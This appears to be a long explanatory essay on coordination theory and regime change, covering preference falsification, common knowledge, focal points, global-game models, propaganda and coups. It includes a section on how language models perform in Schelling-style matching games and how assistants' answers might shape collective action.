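People who dislike a government may not tell even their friends. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for people misrepresenting their wants in public because of what they expect from others. In a dictatorship, where praising the leader is safe and criticising him is not, each person's praise adds to the pressure on everyone else. Kuran (1989) argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* that preference falsification can make a government look unshakeable even when a small increase in the apparent size of the opposition could bring it down.

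Suppose ten people all hate the government. One will protest alone, two will join once they see 2 others protesting, and the remaining seven need to see 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others respectively. Only one person protests. If one of the two who need 2 others becomes braver and needs only 1, she joins the lone protester. The next person then sees the 2 he needs, and the rest follow one by one until all ten are protesting. But if the person who needs 9 others becomes braver and needs only 8, there is still only one protester. An observer who saw one protester and nine quiet citizens could not tell how close the government was to falling.

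Kuran applied this account to the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe, which surprised the governments, their opponents and foreign experts alike. By hiding their dislike of communist rule, people had misled each other about the chances of an uprising. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Kuran stressed that people dislike falsifying their preferences and are worse off for it, which gives them a reason to stop once it looks safe. The revolutions fit the theory well, but they don't isolate the effect of expectations, because the Soviet Union had also made clear that it would no longer send troops to save its allies. The force behind these governments therefore changed along with people's expectations. Experts' failure to foresee the revolutions also gives little support to a theory that says revolutions are hard to foresee.

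### An experiment on husbands in Riyadh

Preference falsification can leave most people wrong about what most people think, a condition psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, cite a finding that most white Americans in 1968 greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. Their own study changed people's beliefs about each other and measured the effects.

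In October 2017, researchers brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 from the same part of the city. The average participant knew 15 of the others in the room. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many of the others had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess, and about three-quarters guessed too low. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Finally, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs.

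Of the men who saw no figures, 23 per cent chose the service, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who saw them. The whole increase came from men who had guessed too low. In follow-up calls three to five months later, the men who had seen the figures were more likely to report that their wives had applied for a job outside the home (about 16 per cent, against 6 per cent of the other men) or had interviewed for one (about 6 per cent against 1). The study was too small to detect a change in employment, and the follow-up relied on what husbands said.

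In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Of those who were told nothing about men's views, 18 per cent chose the malls. The share was 15 points higher among women who were told that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women's right to work outside the home.

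The men might have given the researchers an answer they thought respectable. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues asked some respondents in the national survey only how many statements on a list they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal a view on any single one. Estimated support was 80 per cent, almost the same as with direct questions. But the gap between actual and perceived support depends on the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* found a similar underestimate among students at King Saud University, but markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family.

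This is much better evidence than a revolution, because the men who learned the truth were chosen at random. But they saw the figures privately, on their own screens, and the experiment concerns the fear of disapproval. A husband who learns that his neighbours approve has less to fear even if they never find out that he knows. A taxpayer or a protester needs others to act with her, so the same private correction might work no better for her than the letter under the door.

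### Common and contested political knowledge

Governments differ in which facts they need their citizens to agree on. In *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguish common political knowledge, on which people broadly agree, from contested political knowledge, on which they do not. They argue that stable autocracies and stable democracies need opposite combinations of the two.

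| | Stable autocracy | Stable democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who will rule, and with what goals | Common | Contested |
| Which political groups exist, how much support they have and which could join forces | Contested | Common |

A dictator benefits when everyone expects him to stay in power and nobody can tell how strong the opposition is. In a democracy, rival parties compete because they do not know who will win, but they must agree on how elections work and who the real competitors are.

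Farrell and Schneier explain why similar disinformation stabilizes the government in Russia but destabilizes politics in the United States. The disinformation floods public debate with false stories, invented groups and accusations that real groups are fake. In an autocracy, potential opponents can then no longer tell which movements are genuine or how many people support them, so each is less willing to take a risk. Democracy, however, needs people to know that others will accept election results, since the losers normally accept a result partly because they expect everyone else to. If they come to doubt that the count was honest, or can't tell whether others trust it, defying the result looks more likely to succeed.

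Autocracies have the opposite weakness, because open communication can show opponents of the government how many others share their view. In *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), Farrell and Schneier give the example of Tunisia before the Arab Spring. The government hid how many people hated it by making everyone support it in public, but it was slow to notice that citizens were telling each other on Facebook how they felt. When an incident set off a protest, these citizens could quickly organise mass demonstrations.

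The argument rests on examples like this one, and Farrell and Schneier use "common knowledge" more loosely than Lewis or Aumann, to mean broad agreement. Their distinction also implies that falsehoods steady an autocracy only while it stays clear that the ruler is in charge. Widespread rumours that he was dying, or that his generals had deserted him, would undermine the common knowledge he depends on.

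### Creating common knowledge and preventing it

One way to move people from one equilibrium to another without changing their preferences is to create common knowledge. Lewis's conditions require an event that people notice, that they expect others to notice, and from which they expect others to draw the same conclusion. As with the rumour of 600 refusers, the conclusion does not have to be true, so a faked majority can work as well as a real one.

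Someone who wants to preserve the current equilibrium can try to prevent common knowledge by breaking any one of these conditions. A government can ban the meeting, so there is nothing to notice. It can let people learn a fact only one at a time, so nobody knows who else has learned it. Or it can spread so many competing accounts of the fact that nobody can predict how others will interpret it.

The penalties affect which of the two is easier. In the tax example, a subject refuses only if she thinks general refusal is more than 8/9 (about 89 per cent) likely, so the ruler is safe while everyone sees at least a one-in-nine chance that the others will all pay. If the fine were 3 instead of 10, she would refuse once she thought general refusal more than 37 per cent likely, and the ruler would have to create much more doubt that others would refuse. She will also pay if she is sure that her neighbours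 hate the tax but suspects that they are unsure of each other, so the ruler does not have to make her doubt their opinion of it.

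## Focal points: how one outcome is picked without agreement

The thousand taxpayers could all hate the tax, know that everyone else hates it, and still fail to end it because they don't know when the others will refuse to pay. Suppose the ruler collects the tax every month on the same terms as before, and each subject is willing to refuse once in the coming year if enough others refuse in the same month. If they choose their months at random, about 83 refuse each month. The officers can fine all of them, so refusing costs 10 instead of 2. The subjects need to settle on one month without holding a meeting that the ruler could break up.

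### Meeting in New York

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) posed a similar puzzle. Two people must meet in New York City but have not arranged a place or time and cannot contact each other. Schelling tried this on people in New Haven, Connecticut. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, where trains from New Haven arrive, and nearly all chose noon. When 42 people tried to name the same side of a coin, 36 said heads. When a group tried to write the same positive number, two-fifths wrote 1.

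Schelling called such answers focal points, and the way they stand out is usually called salience. Salience depends on who is choosing. Schelling remarked that ordinary people lost in a circular area might go to its centre to find each other, but only mathematicians would meet at the centre of gravity of an irregular area. A unique option also makes it easier to coordinate. One of his maps showed a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each went to a different one.

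People choose a focal point because they expect others to choose it, and it may have few other merits. In another of Schelling's games, two players had to pick the same letter out of five. The prizes depended on the letter, and neither player knew what the other stood to win. One player proposed R, his own best letter, and then learned that the rules allowed no further communication. Eight of the nine people who received this proposal chose R, although it paid them only $2 and L would have paid $5. They had no reason to think that their partner would choose L, and a mismatch paid nothing.

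Schelling applied the idea to riots and revolts. Only a large crowd protects its members, so people who want to riot need to know where and when others will act. A leader could tell them, but the police can arrest a leader. An incident that everyone hears about can coordinate them without one, and *Understanding Riots*, an article in the *Cato Journal*, calls it a "Schelling incident". Schelling added that mobs may find it hard to gather in a city with no obvious central point. He also suggested that mutual expectations might explain why only some countries can collect income tax.

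### Experiments on matching

Schelling admitted that his sample was unscientific, and people can also give the same answer because they have similar tastes. In an experiment published in 1994, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested for this by asking some people just to pick an answer and rewarding others for matching a partner. The answers agreed more often when people were trying to match. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design for 301 Americans, who answered twelve questions such as naming a city or a colour. Two people gave the same answer 14 per cent of the time when picking freely and 31 per cent of the time when rewarded for matching. People picking freely named Paris slightly more often than New York, but half of those trying to match said New York.

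People can try to match each other's choices in several ways. They can name whatever comes to mind first, which researchers call primary salience, or whatever they think will come to the other person's mind first, which is called secondary salience. They can also look for a rule that gives only one answer, such as choosing the smallest positive whole number, which is 1.

Famous options can stop people from coordinating on the odd one out. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) offered students $5 for matching on one of three names. When the names were Tianjin and two little-known American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, 64 per cent of the students chose Tianjin, the only city. When the names were Shanghai, Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, only 38 per cent chose the city, and the students matched no more often than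 if they had picked at random. Yet 92 per cent of another group chose Shanghai when asked to find the odd one out. If the same holds in politics, an opposition with several famous leaders may struggle to unite behind any of them, and may overlook a lesser-known candidate who differs from the rest.

### When people want different matches

In those experiments, every match was worth the same to both players. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) compared such games with games in which the two players' payoffs differed. One game was a choice between Chicago skyscrapers. When payoffs were equal, people often matched on the option with the salient label. When payoffs differed even slightly, the labels lost much of their effect and many pairs failed to match.

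People who want to coordinate can fail when they prefer different outcomes. In one version of heads or tails, Ann gets 3 and Ben gets 2 if both say heads, Ann gets 2 and Ben gets 3 if both say tails, and neither gets anything if they differ. They therefore get nothing if both name their own favourite or both give way. In one equilibrium, each names their own favourite 60 per cent of the time, and they match 48 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they tossed coins. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* favours a different explanation, in which people vary in how many steps ahead they think. Some name their own favourite, while others expect this and give way, so two people who think the same number of steps ahead fail to match.

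Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger prizes made people choose the same salient option more often when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal.

Schelling, who had tried the same 3-and-2 game, was more optimistic. He thought the disadvantaged player would often accept the focal outcome, knowing that the other expected it. But going by the choices he reported, two players drawn at random would match about 75 per cent of the time with equal prizes and only 58 per cent with unequal ones. Coordination held up better in another of his games. Players A, B and C each had to write those three letters in the same order, with $3 for the player whose letter came first, $2 for the second and $1 for the third. On his figures, all three would write them alphabetically about 55 per cent of the time, while random choices would agree only 3 per cent of the time. A focal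 point may therefore survive a conflict of interest when those who dislike it have no obvious alternative to coordinate on.

In politics the payoffs nearly always differ. The law professor Richard McAdams distinguishes three types of coordination game in a book reviewed in *Law, Coercion, and Expression* (Rasmusen, 2015). In pure coordination, people do not mind which option they match on. In an assurance game, they all prefer the same outcome, but aiming for it alone is risky. In a battle of the sexes, they want to match but disagree about which option to match on, like Ann and Ben. Opponents of a ruler often face all three. Most of them care little which day they march, so a salient date can settle that. Deciding whether to march is an assurance game. Deciding who should govern afterwards is a battle of the sexes, and the experiments suggest that salience will help much less there. A ruler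 can therefore try to divide his opponents by getting them to discuss who would hold which ministry.

### Ways to make an option stand out

Anyone who wants people to converge on something can try to make it stand out. They can name a date, for example, such as an anniversary that people already know. On 17 November 1989, students in Prague marched to mark fifty years since the Nazis closed the Czech universities, an occasion the communist authorities could hardly forbid. Police beat the marchers, larger protests followed, and the party leadership resigned a week later.

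Precedent can make a place the obvious one to gather in. When Ukraine's government shelved an agreement with the European Union in November 2013, protesters went to the Maidan, the central square in Kyiv where crowds had helped overturn a fraudulent election in 2004. Governments can try to remove such a place. In March 2011 Bahrain's security forces cleared protesters from the Pearl Roundabout in Manama, and the government then demolished the monument at its centre.

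People can coordinate around a regular event without an organiser. People in Leipzig had gone to peace prayers at St Nicholas Church on Mondays for years, so by the autumn of 1989 anyone who wanted to demonstrate knew where to go and when. About 70,000 people turned out on 9 October.

Naming a threshold gives people a shared idea of how much support is enough. In 2013 the Egyptian campaign Tamarod set out to collect 15 million signatures against President Mohamed Morsi, because about 13 million people had voted for him. Its deadline was the first anniversary of his inauguration. Huge crowds protested that day. The army removed him three days later, though it had its own reasons for doing so.

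A movement can also name a leader. In January 2019 the Venezuelan opposition united behind Juan Guaidó. He was not its best-known politician, but he was head of the National Assembly, and by the opposition's reading of the constitution this gave only him a claim to the presidency. The army stayed with President Nicolás Maduro.

Being first can matter too. On 9 November 1918 the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann proclaimed a German republic from the parliament building in Berlin, about two hours before the revolutionary Karl Liebknecht proclaimed a socialist one from the royal palace. Scheidemann's republic prevailed, but his party also had far more supporters than Liebknecht did. None of these cases can show how much salience contributed, and many anniversaries pass without protest.

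### Language models in Schelling's games

Ballestero and colleagues also put their twelve questions to 16 language models released in 2024 and 2025, asking each model every question 50 times under each set of instructions. The instructions were to pick freely, to try to match a partner's answer, or to avoid matching it.

| Chance that two players give the same answer | Picking freely | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
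|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models matched each other much more often than people did, but sometimes on different answers from those people chose. When trying to match on a car maker, 47 per cent of people said Ford and 23 per cent said Toyota, while the models said Toyota 98 per cent of the time. On these figures, a person and a model would match about 23 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two people.

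*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that about 50 people had answered in earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A mixed group of seven models matched each other's answers about as well as people did on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People guessing each other's choice mostly said 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Letting a model reason for longer did not help, and one model often ended up choosing the first option on the list.

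Aharon and colleagues then pooled people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, a model from OpenAI. They scored matching as a multiple of what random choice would produce. People trying to match had scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham, and adding the model lowered the scores by 0.54 and 0.87. When the researchers prompted the model to answer as a local would, the scores fell by only 0.09 and 0.49. A model can therefore get closer to a population's focal points when its prompt identifies that population.

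The same researchers tested models in a game with conflicting interests. Two players separately decide who should get each disc on a board. If they agree about a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. One salient rule is to give each disc to whoever is nearer, and the models behaved much like players who follow it. Across the games, two people earned about 51 points between them, while a person and a model earned about 61. But the people's choices came from an earlier study in which they were not playing against a model, so the result does not show how people would treat a machine they knew was giving way.

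### Default answers and tailored answers

If millions of people put the same question to the same assistant, its usual answer could become a focal point. The taxpayers' choice of month shows how much difference this might make. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, 36 per cent of the people trying to match on a month chose November, the month they took part. If the taxpayers chose the same way, 360 would refuse together and the expected fine would be 2.78, still more than the tax. The models chose January 51 per cent of the time. If each taxpayer took her month from one of these models, about 510 would refuse together and the expected fine would fall to 1.96, just low enough to make refusing worthwhile.

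The taxpayers would also need to know that the others were getting the same advice. An answer on a private screen doesn't show them this unless they believe that the assistant gives everyone the same one. One of Schelling's games shows how an adviser can create that belief. A player who had lost $16 and the player who had found it had to agree on a reward without talking. A respected mediator suggested a reward of $5 and told each player that he was making the same suggestion to the other. All 15 people who played followed it. An assistant that did this for millions of users would be a correlation device, and whoever set its default answer could choose the focal point. Even without such an assurance, people who get their first ideas from the same model will more often think of the same thing. This would hinder protesters who want to scatter so that the police cannot surround them, since copies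 of a model often gave the same answer even when the task was to give different ones.

Tailored answers could have the opposite effect. Suppose the assistant recommends a month to each taxpayer based on when she gets paid, and the recommendations are spread evenly over four months. Each month then has 250 potential refusers, the expected fine is 4, and nobody gains by refusing. This can happen even if all the advice is true and nobody's opinion of the ruler changes.

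Some indirect evidence supports this. When Ballestero and colleagues gave the models personas based on the age, occupation and other traits of their human participants, different models matched less often. Schelling found that extra details could have a similar effect on people. He asked two players with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without talking, and most divided it in proportion to income, as $10 and $15. When he added information about family size and spending habits, most players split the tax equally instead. An equal split was still a simple rule they could use, but taxpayers choosing among twelve months have no such rule.

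These experiments did not test whether people would act on an assistant's advice, so how far real users would follow it is still a guess. Old focal points should be harder to disrupt than new ones, because people already know them, as people in Kyiv know to gather at the Maidan. Tailored advice would do the most damage when people need a new focal point quickly, such as a date for the next march or a successor to a leader the police have just arrested.

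## How much information can move an outcome: the mathematics of regime change

The thousand taxpayers all knew that the ruler could fine exactly 100 people, and were unsure only about what the others would do. Real subjects also have to guess how strong their government is, and each has slightly different evidence, such as something a cousin in the police said. In the 1990s economists found that even tiny differences in evidence can eliminate all but one equilibrium in a coordination game.

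### Attack or stay at home

In the standard model, each of a very large number of citizens either attacks the regime or stays at home. The regime falls if the share who attack is at least θ, which measures its strength. Each attacker loses *t*, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the danger and trouble of attacking, and gains 1 if the regime falls. She therefore ends up with 1 − *t* if it falls and −*t* if it survives. A citizen who stays at home gets 0 either way, so she should attack if she thinks the regime's chance of falling is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.6, for example, she needs to think that chance is above 60 per cent.

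If the regime's strength, θ, is 0 or less, the regime falls even when nobody attacks, and if θ is above 1, it survives even when everybody does. Suppose θ is 0.3 and this is common knowledge. If citizens expect everyone else to attack, they all attack, and each gains 0.4. If they expect everyone else to stay at home, they all stay, because a lone attacker would lose 0.6. Both equilibria exist for every θ between 0 and 1, and the model does not determine which one occurs.

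### Small private errors leave one equilibrium

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 how to get a definite prediction, using what they called global games. Morris and Shin applied the method to speculative currency attacks in 1998, and others have since used it for bank runs and revolutions.

Suppose that each citizen has her own estimate of θ, equal to the true strength plus a private error. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and citizens know nothing else about the regime's strength. They attack if their estimate is below some cutoff *k*, and the regime falls if its true strength is below some critical value *s*. Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a bell curve lying below the point *z* standard deviations above its centre. Two conditions then determine *s*:

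1. A regime of strength *s* only just falls, so the share of citizens with estimates below *k* must equal *s*. This means that Φ((*k* − *s*)/σ) = *s*.
2. A citizen whose estimate is exactly *k* is undecided, so she must think that the regime will fall with probability *t*. This means that Φ((*s* − *k*)/σ) = *t*.

Because a bell curve is symmetrical, the two left-hand sides add up to 1, so *s* + *t* = 1. The regime therefore falls if its strength is below 1 − *t*. With *t* = 0.6, this threshold is 0.4, however small the errors are.

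The undecided citizen doesn't know how her estimate compares with other people's, so she thinks the share of people with lower estimates, who will attack, is equally likely to be anything from none to all. A regime of strength 0.4 falls if at least 40 per cent attack. She thinks this is 60 per cent likely, which is exactly the chance she needs to join them.

The same reasoning rules out any other equilibrium. People with estimates far below 0 will attack whatever the others do. If everyone with an estimate below 0.1 is certain to attack and the errors are small, a citizen whose estimate is 0.1 gives the regime at least a 90 per cent chance of falling, so she attacks too, and so do people slightly above her. This boundary keeps moving up until it reaches 0.4. People with estimates far above 1 will certainly stay at home. If everyone above 0.8 stays at home, a citizen at 0.8 gives the regime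 at most a 20 per cent chance of falling, so she does too, and this second boundary keeps moving down until it reaches 0.4.

A regime of strength 0.5 therefore survives, even though everyone knows they would all gain if they all attacked it. Suppose each person's estimate of its strength is off by at most 0.01. Then everyone knows that the strength is at most 0.52, everyone knows that everyone knows it is at most 0.54, and so on. The limit rises by 0.02 with each step and reaches 1 at the 25th. At the 26th it exceeds 1, so people can no longer rule out a regime too strong to overthrow.

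In Rubinstein's electronic mail game, the two leaders never march, because the chain of reasoning can start only from the case in which marching is hopeless. In a global game, it also starts from regimes so weak that people would attack them even if no one else did, which is why some regimes fall.

This method also gives a single answer in the tax example. Suppose each subject has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of how many people the officers can fine. An undecided subject thinks every number of refusers is equally likely. If the officers can fine 100 people, her expected fine is about 3.30, which is more than the tax of 2, so everyone pays. Everyone would refuse if the officers could fine fewer than about 50 people, the number ten loyal officers can fine. When everyone knew the exact figure, general refusal was an equilibrium for any number up to 200.

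### What a public report adds

Suppose that citizens also see a public report of the regime's strength, such as a newspaper's estimate of how many soldiers would stay loyal, and that the report's error has standard deviation τ. *Crises and Prices*, by Angeletos and Werning, gives the condition for a single equilibrium and credits it to Morris and Shin. The equilibrium is unique, whatever the report contains, if and only if σ, the standard deviation of the error in each citizen's private information, is at most √(2π) × τ², or about 2.5τ².

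If the report is typically off by 0.1, private estimates must therefore typically be off by no more than 0.025. If the report is twice as accurate, the private estimates must be four times as accurate. People with good estimates of their own rely on them more than on the report. Since those estimates differ, people find it harder to predict what the others will do, and this difficulty removes the extra equilibria.

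For *t* = 0.6 and a report that is typically off by 0.1, the model gives these results:

| Strength according to the report | Regime falls below this strength if private errors are typically 0.02 | Regime falls below this strength if private errors are typically 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.10 or 0.999 |
| 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.01 or 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.003 or 0.984 |

With private errors of 0.02, there is only one equilibrium, but the report still has a large effect. A citizen judging the regime's strength gives the report less than 4 per cent of the weight, so raising the reported strength from 0.4 to 0.5 raises her estimate by only about 0.004. Yet the strength below which the regime falls drops from 0.39 to 0.19, so a regime of strength 0.3 that would have fallen now survives. The threshold moves this much because each citizen knows that the others have seen the same report and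 have become slightly less likely to attack.

With private errors of 0.05, the report no longer determines the outcome. If the reported strength is 0.4, there are two stable equilibria, one in which almost any regime survives and one in which almost any regime falls, with an unstable equilibrium between them. Either outcome is then possible without any change in what people know about the regime.

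People also create public information by acting where others can see them. Angeletos and Werning added a financial market to the game. They also studied a version, motivated by bank runs and riots, in which everyone gets a rough view of how many others are attacking. As private estimates become more accurate, the market price or the size of the attack becomes a more accurate public signal. The version with a market always has several equilibria when the errors are small enough. Accurate private information therefore leads to a single outcome only if people's actions do not make it public.

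*Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to change what people believe about the extent of opposition to the government. This model also has more than one equilibrium. A revolution may happen in one and certainly does not in the other.

### When the regime biases what people see

So far the errors have been accidental. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) studies a regime that can secretly make itself look stronger, at a cost. Citizens know it may be doing this, but they can't simply subtract the bias, because its size depends on the regime's actual strength, which they don't know. A regime that will fall anyway has no reason to pay for propaganda, and a very strong one hardly needs it. The game still has only one equilibrium.

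Edmond found that such a regime becomes harder to overthrow if each citizen's signal is precise enough. Suppose that citizens attack if they estimate the regime's strength at below 0.5, and that a regime with a true strength of 0.3 adds 0.25 to every estimate, raising the average to 0.55. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31 per cent of them are still below 0.5, just over the 30 per cent needed to bring the regime down. If the standard deviation is 0.02, fewer than 1 per cent are. The same bias pushes more people past the cutoff when their estimates are closer together. Edmond's citizens would also adjust their cutoff, so these figures illustrate the regime's advantage and not the final outcome.

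Having more sources of information usually has the opposite effect. If the regime has to bias each new newspaper or channel separately, manipulation takes more effort as the total amount of information grows, and the regime becomes easier to overthrow. The exception is when controlling information has strong economies of scale, so that biasing many sources takes little more effort than biasing one. A ministry might have such economies if it controls a single AI system that writes the news for fifty sites, but not if it has to threaten fifty editors one by one.

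The opposition can use propaganda too. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) adds an opposition leader who tries to make the regime look weaker, and partisans who attack regardless of what they see. If neither side uses propaganda and *t* is 0.6, making a tenth of the population partisans raises the line from 0.40 to 0.46. It rises by less than 0.10 because some of the partisans would have attacked anyway.

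When both sides can use propaganda, they do so only if the regime's strength is between 0 and 1, since otherwise the outcome is certain. According to the abstract, a regime on the brink of collapse refrains from propaganda. But in the model's solution for *t* = 0.5, the regime and the opposition use equal amounts at the tipping point, so the effects cancel out. Both sides use more propaganda when people's private estimates are more precise, because people then respond more strongly to what they see.

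Lukyanov and Makhmudova assume that citizens take everything at face value, which they admit may overstate the power of propaganda. They mention Belarus in 2020, where an official result of over 80 per cent for President Lukashenko was so implausible that it provoked mass protests.

Open measures against protest also reveal something about the government. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, studied a policymaker who can make attacking less attractive before citizens decide whether to attack, as a government might by announcing longer sentences for protesters. When citizens' own information is fairly imprecise, the signal sent by such a measure helps a strong government but harms a weak one.

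### Do personalised feeds prevent revolt?

Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, uses global games to help explain why capitalism has outlived so many predictions of its end. City squares, single-channel broadcasting and Friday prayers used to give people public signals of discontent. Ova argues that personalised feeds do not, because each user sees something different and does not know what others see. People are left with private signals, so the regime-change game has one equilibrium, in which, according to Ova, they attack the regime only in extreme cases, however great their grievances.

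The mathematics supports the claim that there is one equilibrium, but not the claim that it is nearly always quiet. Ova writes that the entire range of strengths in which people could have coordinated "goes quiet", but by Ova's own formula, regimes with strength below 1 − *t* fall. The diagram illustrating the argument uses *t* = 0.5, so half of the regimes in that range should fall. At *t* = 0.9 only a tenth would, and at *t* = 0.1 nine-tenths would. The conclusion is therefore nearly right where protest is extremely dangerous (high *t*) and wrong where it is fairly safe (low *t*).

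Removing public signals also takes something away from weak regimes. With *t* = 0.6, the model predicts:

| Strength of the regime | If the strength is common knowledge | If people have only private estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.4 | It may fall or survive | It falls |
| Between 0.4 and 1 | It may fall or survive | It survives |

A regime of strength 0.2 can survive when its strength is common knowledge, as long as citizens expect each other to stay at home. If they have only private estimates of its strength, it is certain to fall. Citizens then attack without any common knowledge because each thinks success is likely enough to justify it, though Ova is right that the extent of discontent cannot become common knowledge without a public event.

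Several equilibria can exist even without public news, because the beliefs people already share about the regime work mathematically like a public report. This happens when people's private information is imprecise compared with those shared beliefs. A feed full of entertainment that told users nothing about the regime could therefore leave them able to coordinate on either outcome.

It is also doubtful that feeds make information private in the way the argument requires. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) starts from the observation that algorithmic targeting often shows like-minded people the same content. It cites the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, when many depositors reacted to the same information on Twitter. Basak and colleagues measure similarity by how likely a person thinks it is, given what she has seen, that others have seen the same. They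 prove that in a broad class of coordination games, more similarity enlarges the set of equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy. Greater similarity can therefore make both a mass attack and a mass refusal to attack easier to sustain.

Correlation between people's information is not enough for them to coordinate. In one of their examples, two depositors each get good, middling or bad news about a bank. The news can become more correlated because good news for one depositor coincides less often with bad news for the other and more often with middling news. A depositor with middling news then thinks the other is more likely to have good news and leave her money in the bank, so she has less reason to run. For a feed to help people coordinate, each user must be able to infer from her own screen what the others see on theirs.

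Ova acknowledges that the direction of the effect is "theoretically ambiguous", and cites research in Russia and Africa linking social media and mobile phones to more protest. Ova replies that those studies measured access to communication, while the argument is about curation, which replaces shared content with tailored content. Access and curation could have opposite effects. But feeds also make other people's actions more visible, even if, in Ova's view, they hide how many people are seeing the same thing.

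To test the theory, Ova looks at seven places with mass protests between 2019 and 2024. The government fell in Sri Lanka and Bangladesh, and Ova classifies both as unable to buy off discontent with public money. Lebanon's government was in the same position but did not fall, while Hong Kong, Chile, Iraq and France had room to make concessions. The sample is small, and Ova classified the cases after the events. More importantly, the two governments that fell differed from most of the others in their ability to pay, not in the kind of media their citizens used. Ova attributes the large crowds to physical squares temporarily becoming public signals again. If so, personalised feeds did not stop people from creating such signals when they wanted them.

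Tailored feeds could also help a regime by keeping people from comparing what they have seen. In the model in *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks*, propaganda has the most effect when citizens share almost none of their information with each other or almost all of it, and less in between. Such feeds would bring a society closer to the first condition, while sharing and group chats would move it away.

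### What the models leave out

Most of these games are played only once, but opponents of a government can try again. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) allows repeated attacks. If the regime survives the first attack, everyone learns that it is not among the weakest, and it is always an equilibrium for nobody to attack again. But further attacks can become possible as people gather new private information. If people initially expected the regime to be strong, there can be any number of equilibria, which differ in how many attacks occur and when. Periods when no attack is possible alternate with periods when one may or may not occur, even if the regime's strength never changes and no public news arrives. A long calm under personalised media would therefore be weak evidence that revolt had become impossible.

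The basic game also leaves out free-riding, because only attackers gain when the regime falls. It leaves out disagreement over who should govern next, because everyone faces the same cost and wants the same outcome.

The effects over many years are even less certain. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a review of research on censorship, propaganda, surveillance and repression, lists their long-term effects on public opinion and regime stability among the open questions.

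The basic model's most important simplification is to treat a regime's strength, θ, as a fixed quantity that citizens try to estimate. In Hardin's theory, much of that strength comes from officials and soldiers who obey because they expect their colleagues to. On this view, a rumour that the army is divided can change citizens' estimates of θ, and if soldiers believe the rumour, it also lowers θ itself.

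## Coups: a test of power by expectation

Coups are one of the best available tests of the coordination theory. In a coup, part of the state's armed forces tries to overthrow the government, and every other officer has to guess which side his colleagues will take. A regime's strength is least fixed at such times, and power can change hands within hours while most of the country's weapons stay unused. Free-riding is also harder than in a popular revolt, because an officer who commands troops will have to explain to the winners what he did with them.

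### Battles, elections and coordination games

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh compared three explanations of why some coups succeed. If a coup is like a battle, the stronger or more skilful side should win. If it is like an election among soldiers and politicians, the more popular side should win. If it is a coordination game, the side that officers expect other officers to join should win.

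Singh doubted the first explanation because both sides belong to the same army and hope to govern the country afterwards, so they are reluctant to fight hard. Even Edward Luttwak, whose handbook *Coup d'État* is the standard tactical account of coups, calls them politics that uses "guns as an aid to persuasion" and notes that they rarely succeed if the guns are used much.

Singh's evidence against the second explanation comes largely from Ghana, where he studied seven coups and coup attempts between 1967 and 1981. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose, and that they backed the likely winner to protect themselves and their soldiers. Their account makes sense if backing the loser is dangerous enough, though former officers may prefer to remember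 themselves as prudent rather than partisan.

Suppose an officer prefers the government. He gains 3 if he backs it and it wins, gains 2 if he backs the plotters and they win, and loses 10 if he backs the losing side. He does better by joining the coup if he thinks it is more than 52 per cent likely to succeed. A colleague who prefers the plotters by the same margin would join at 48 per cent. If officers lost nothing by backing the losing side, these thresholds would be 60 and 40 per cent, so a heavier penalty makes an officer's own preference matter less.

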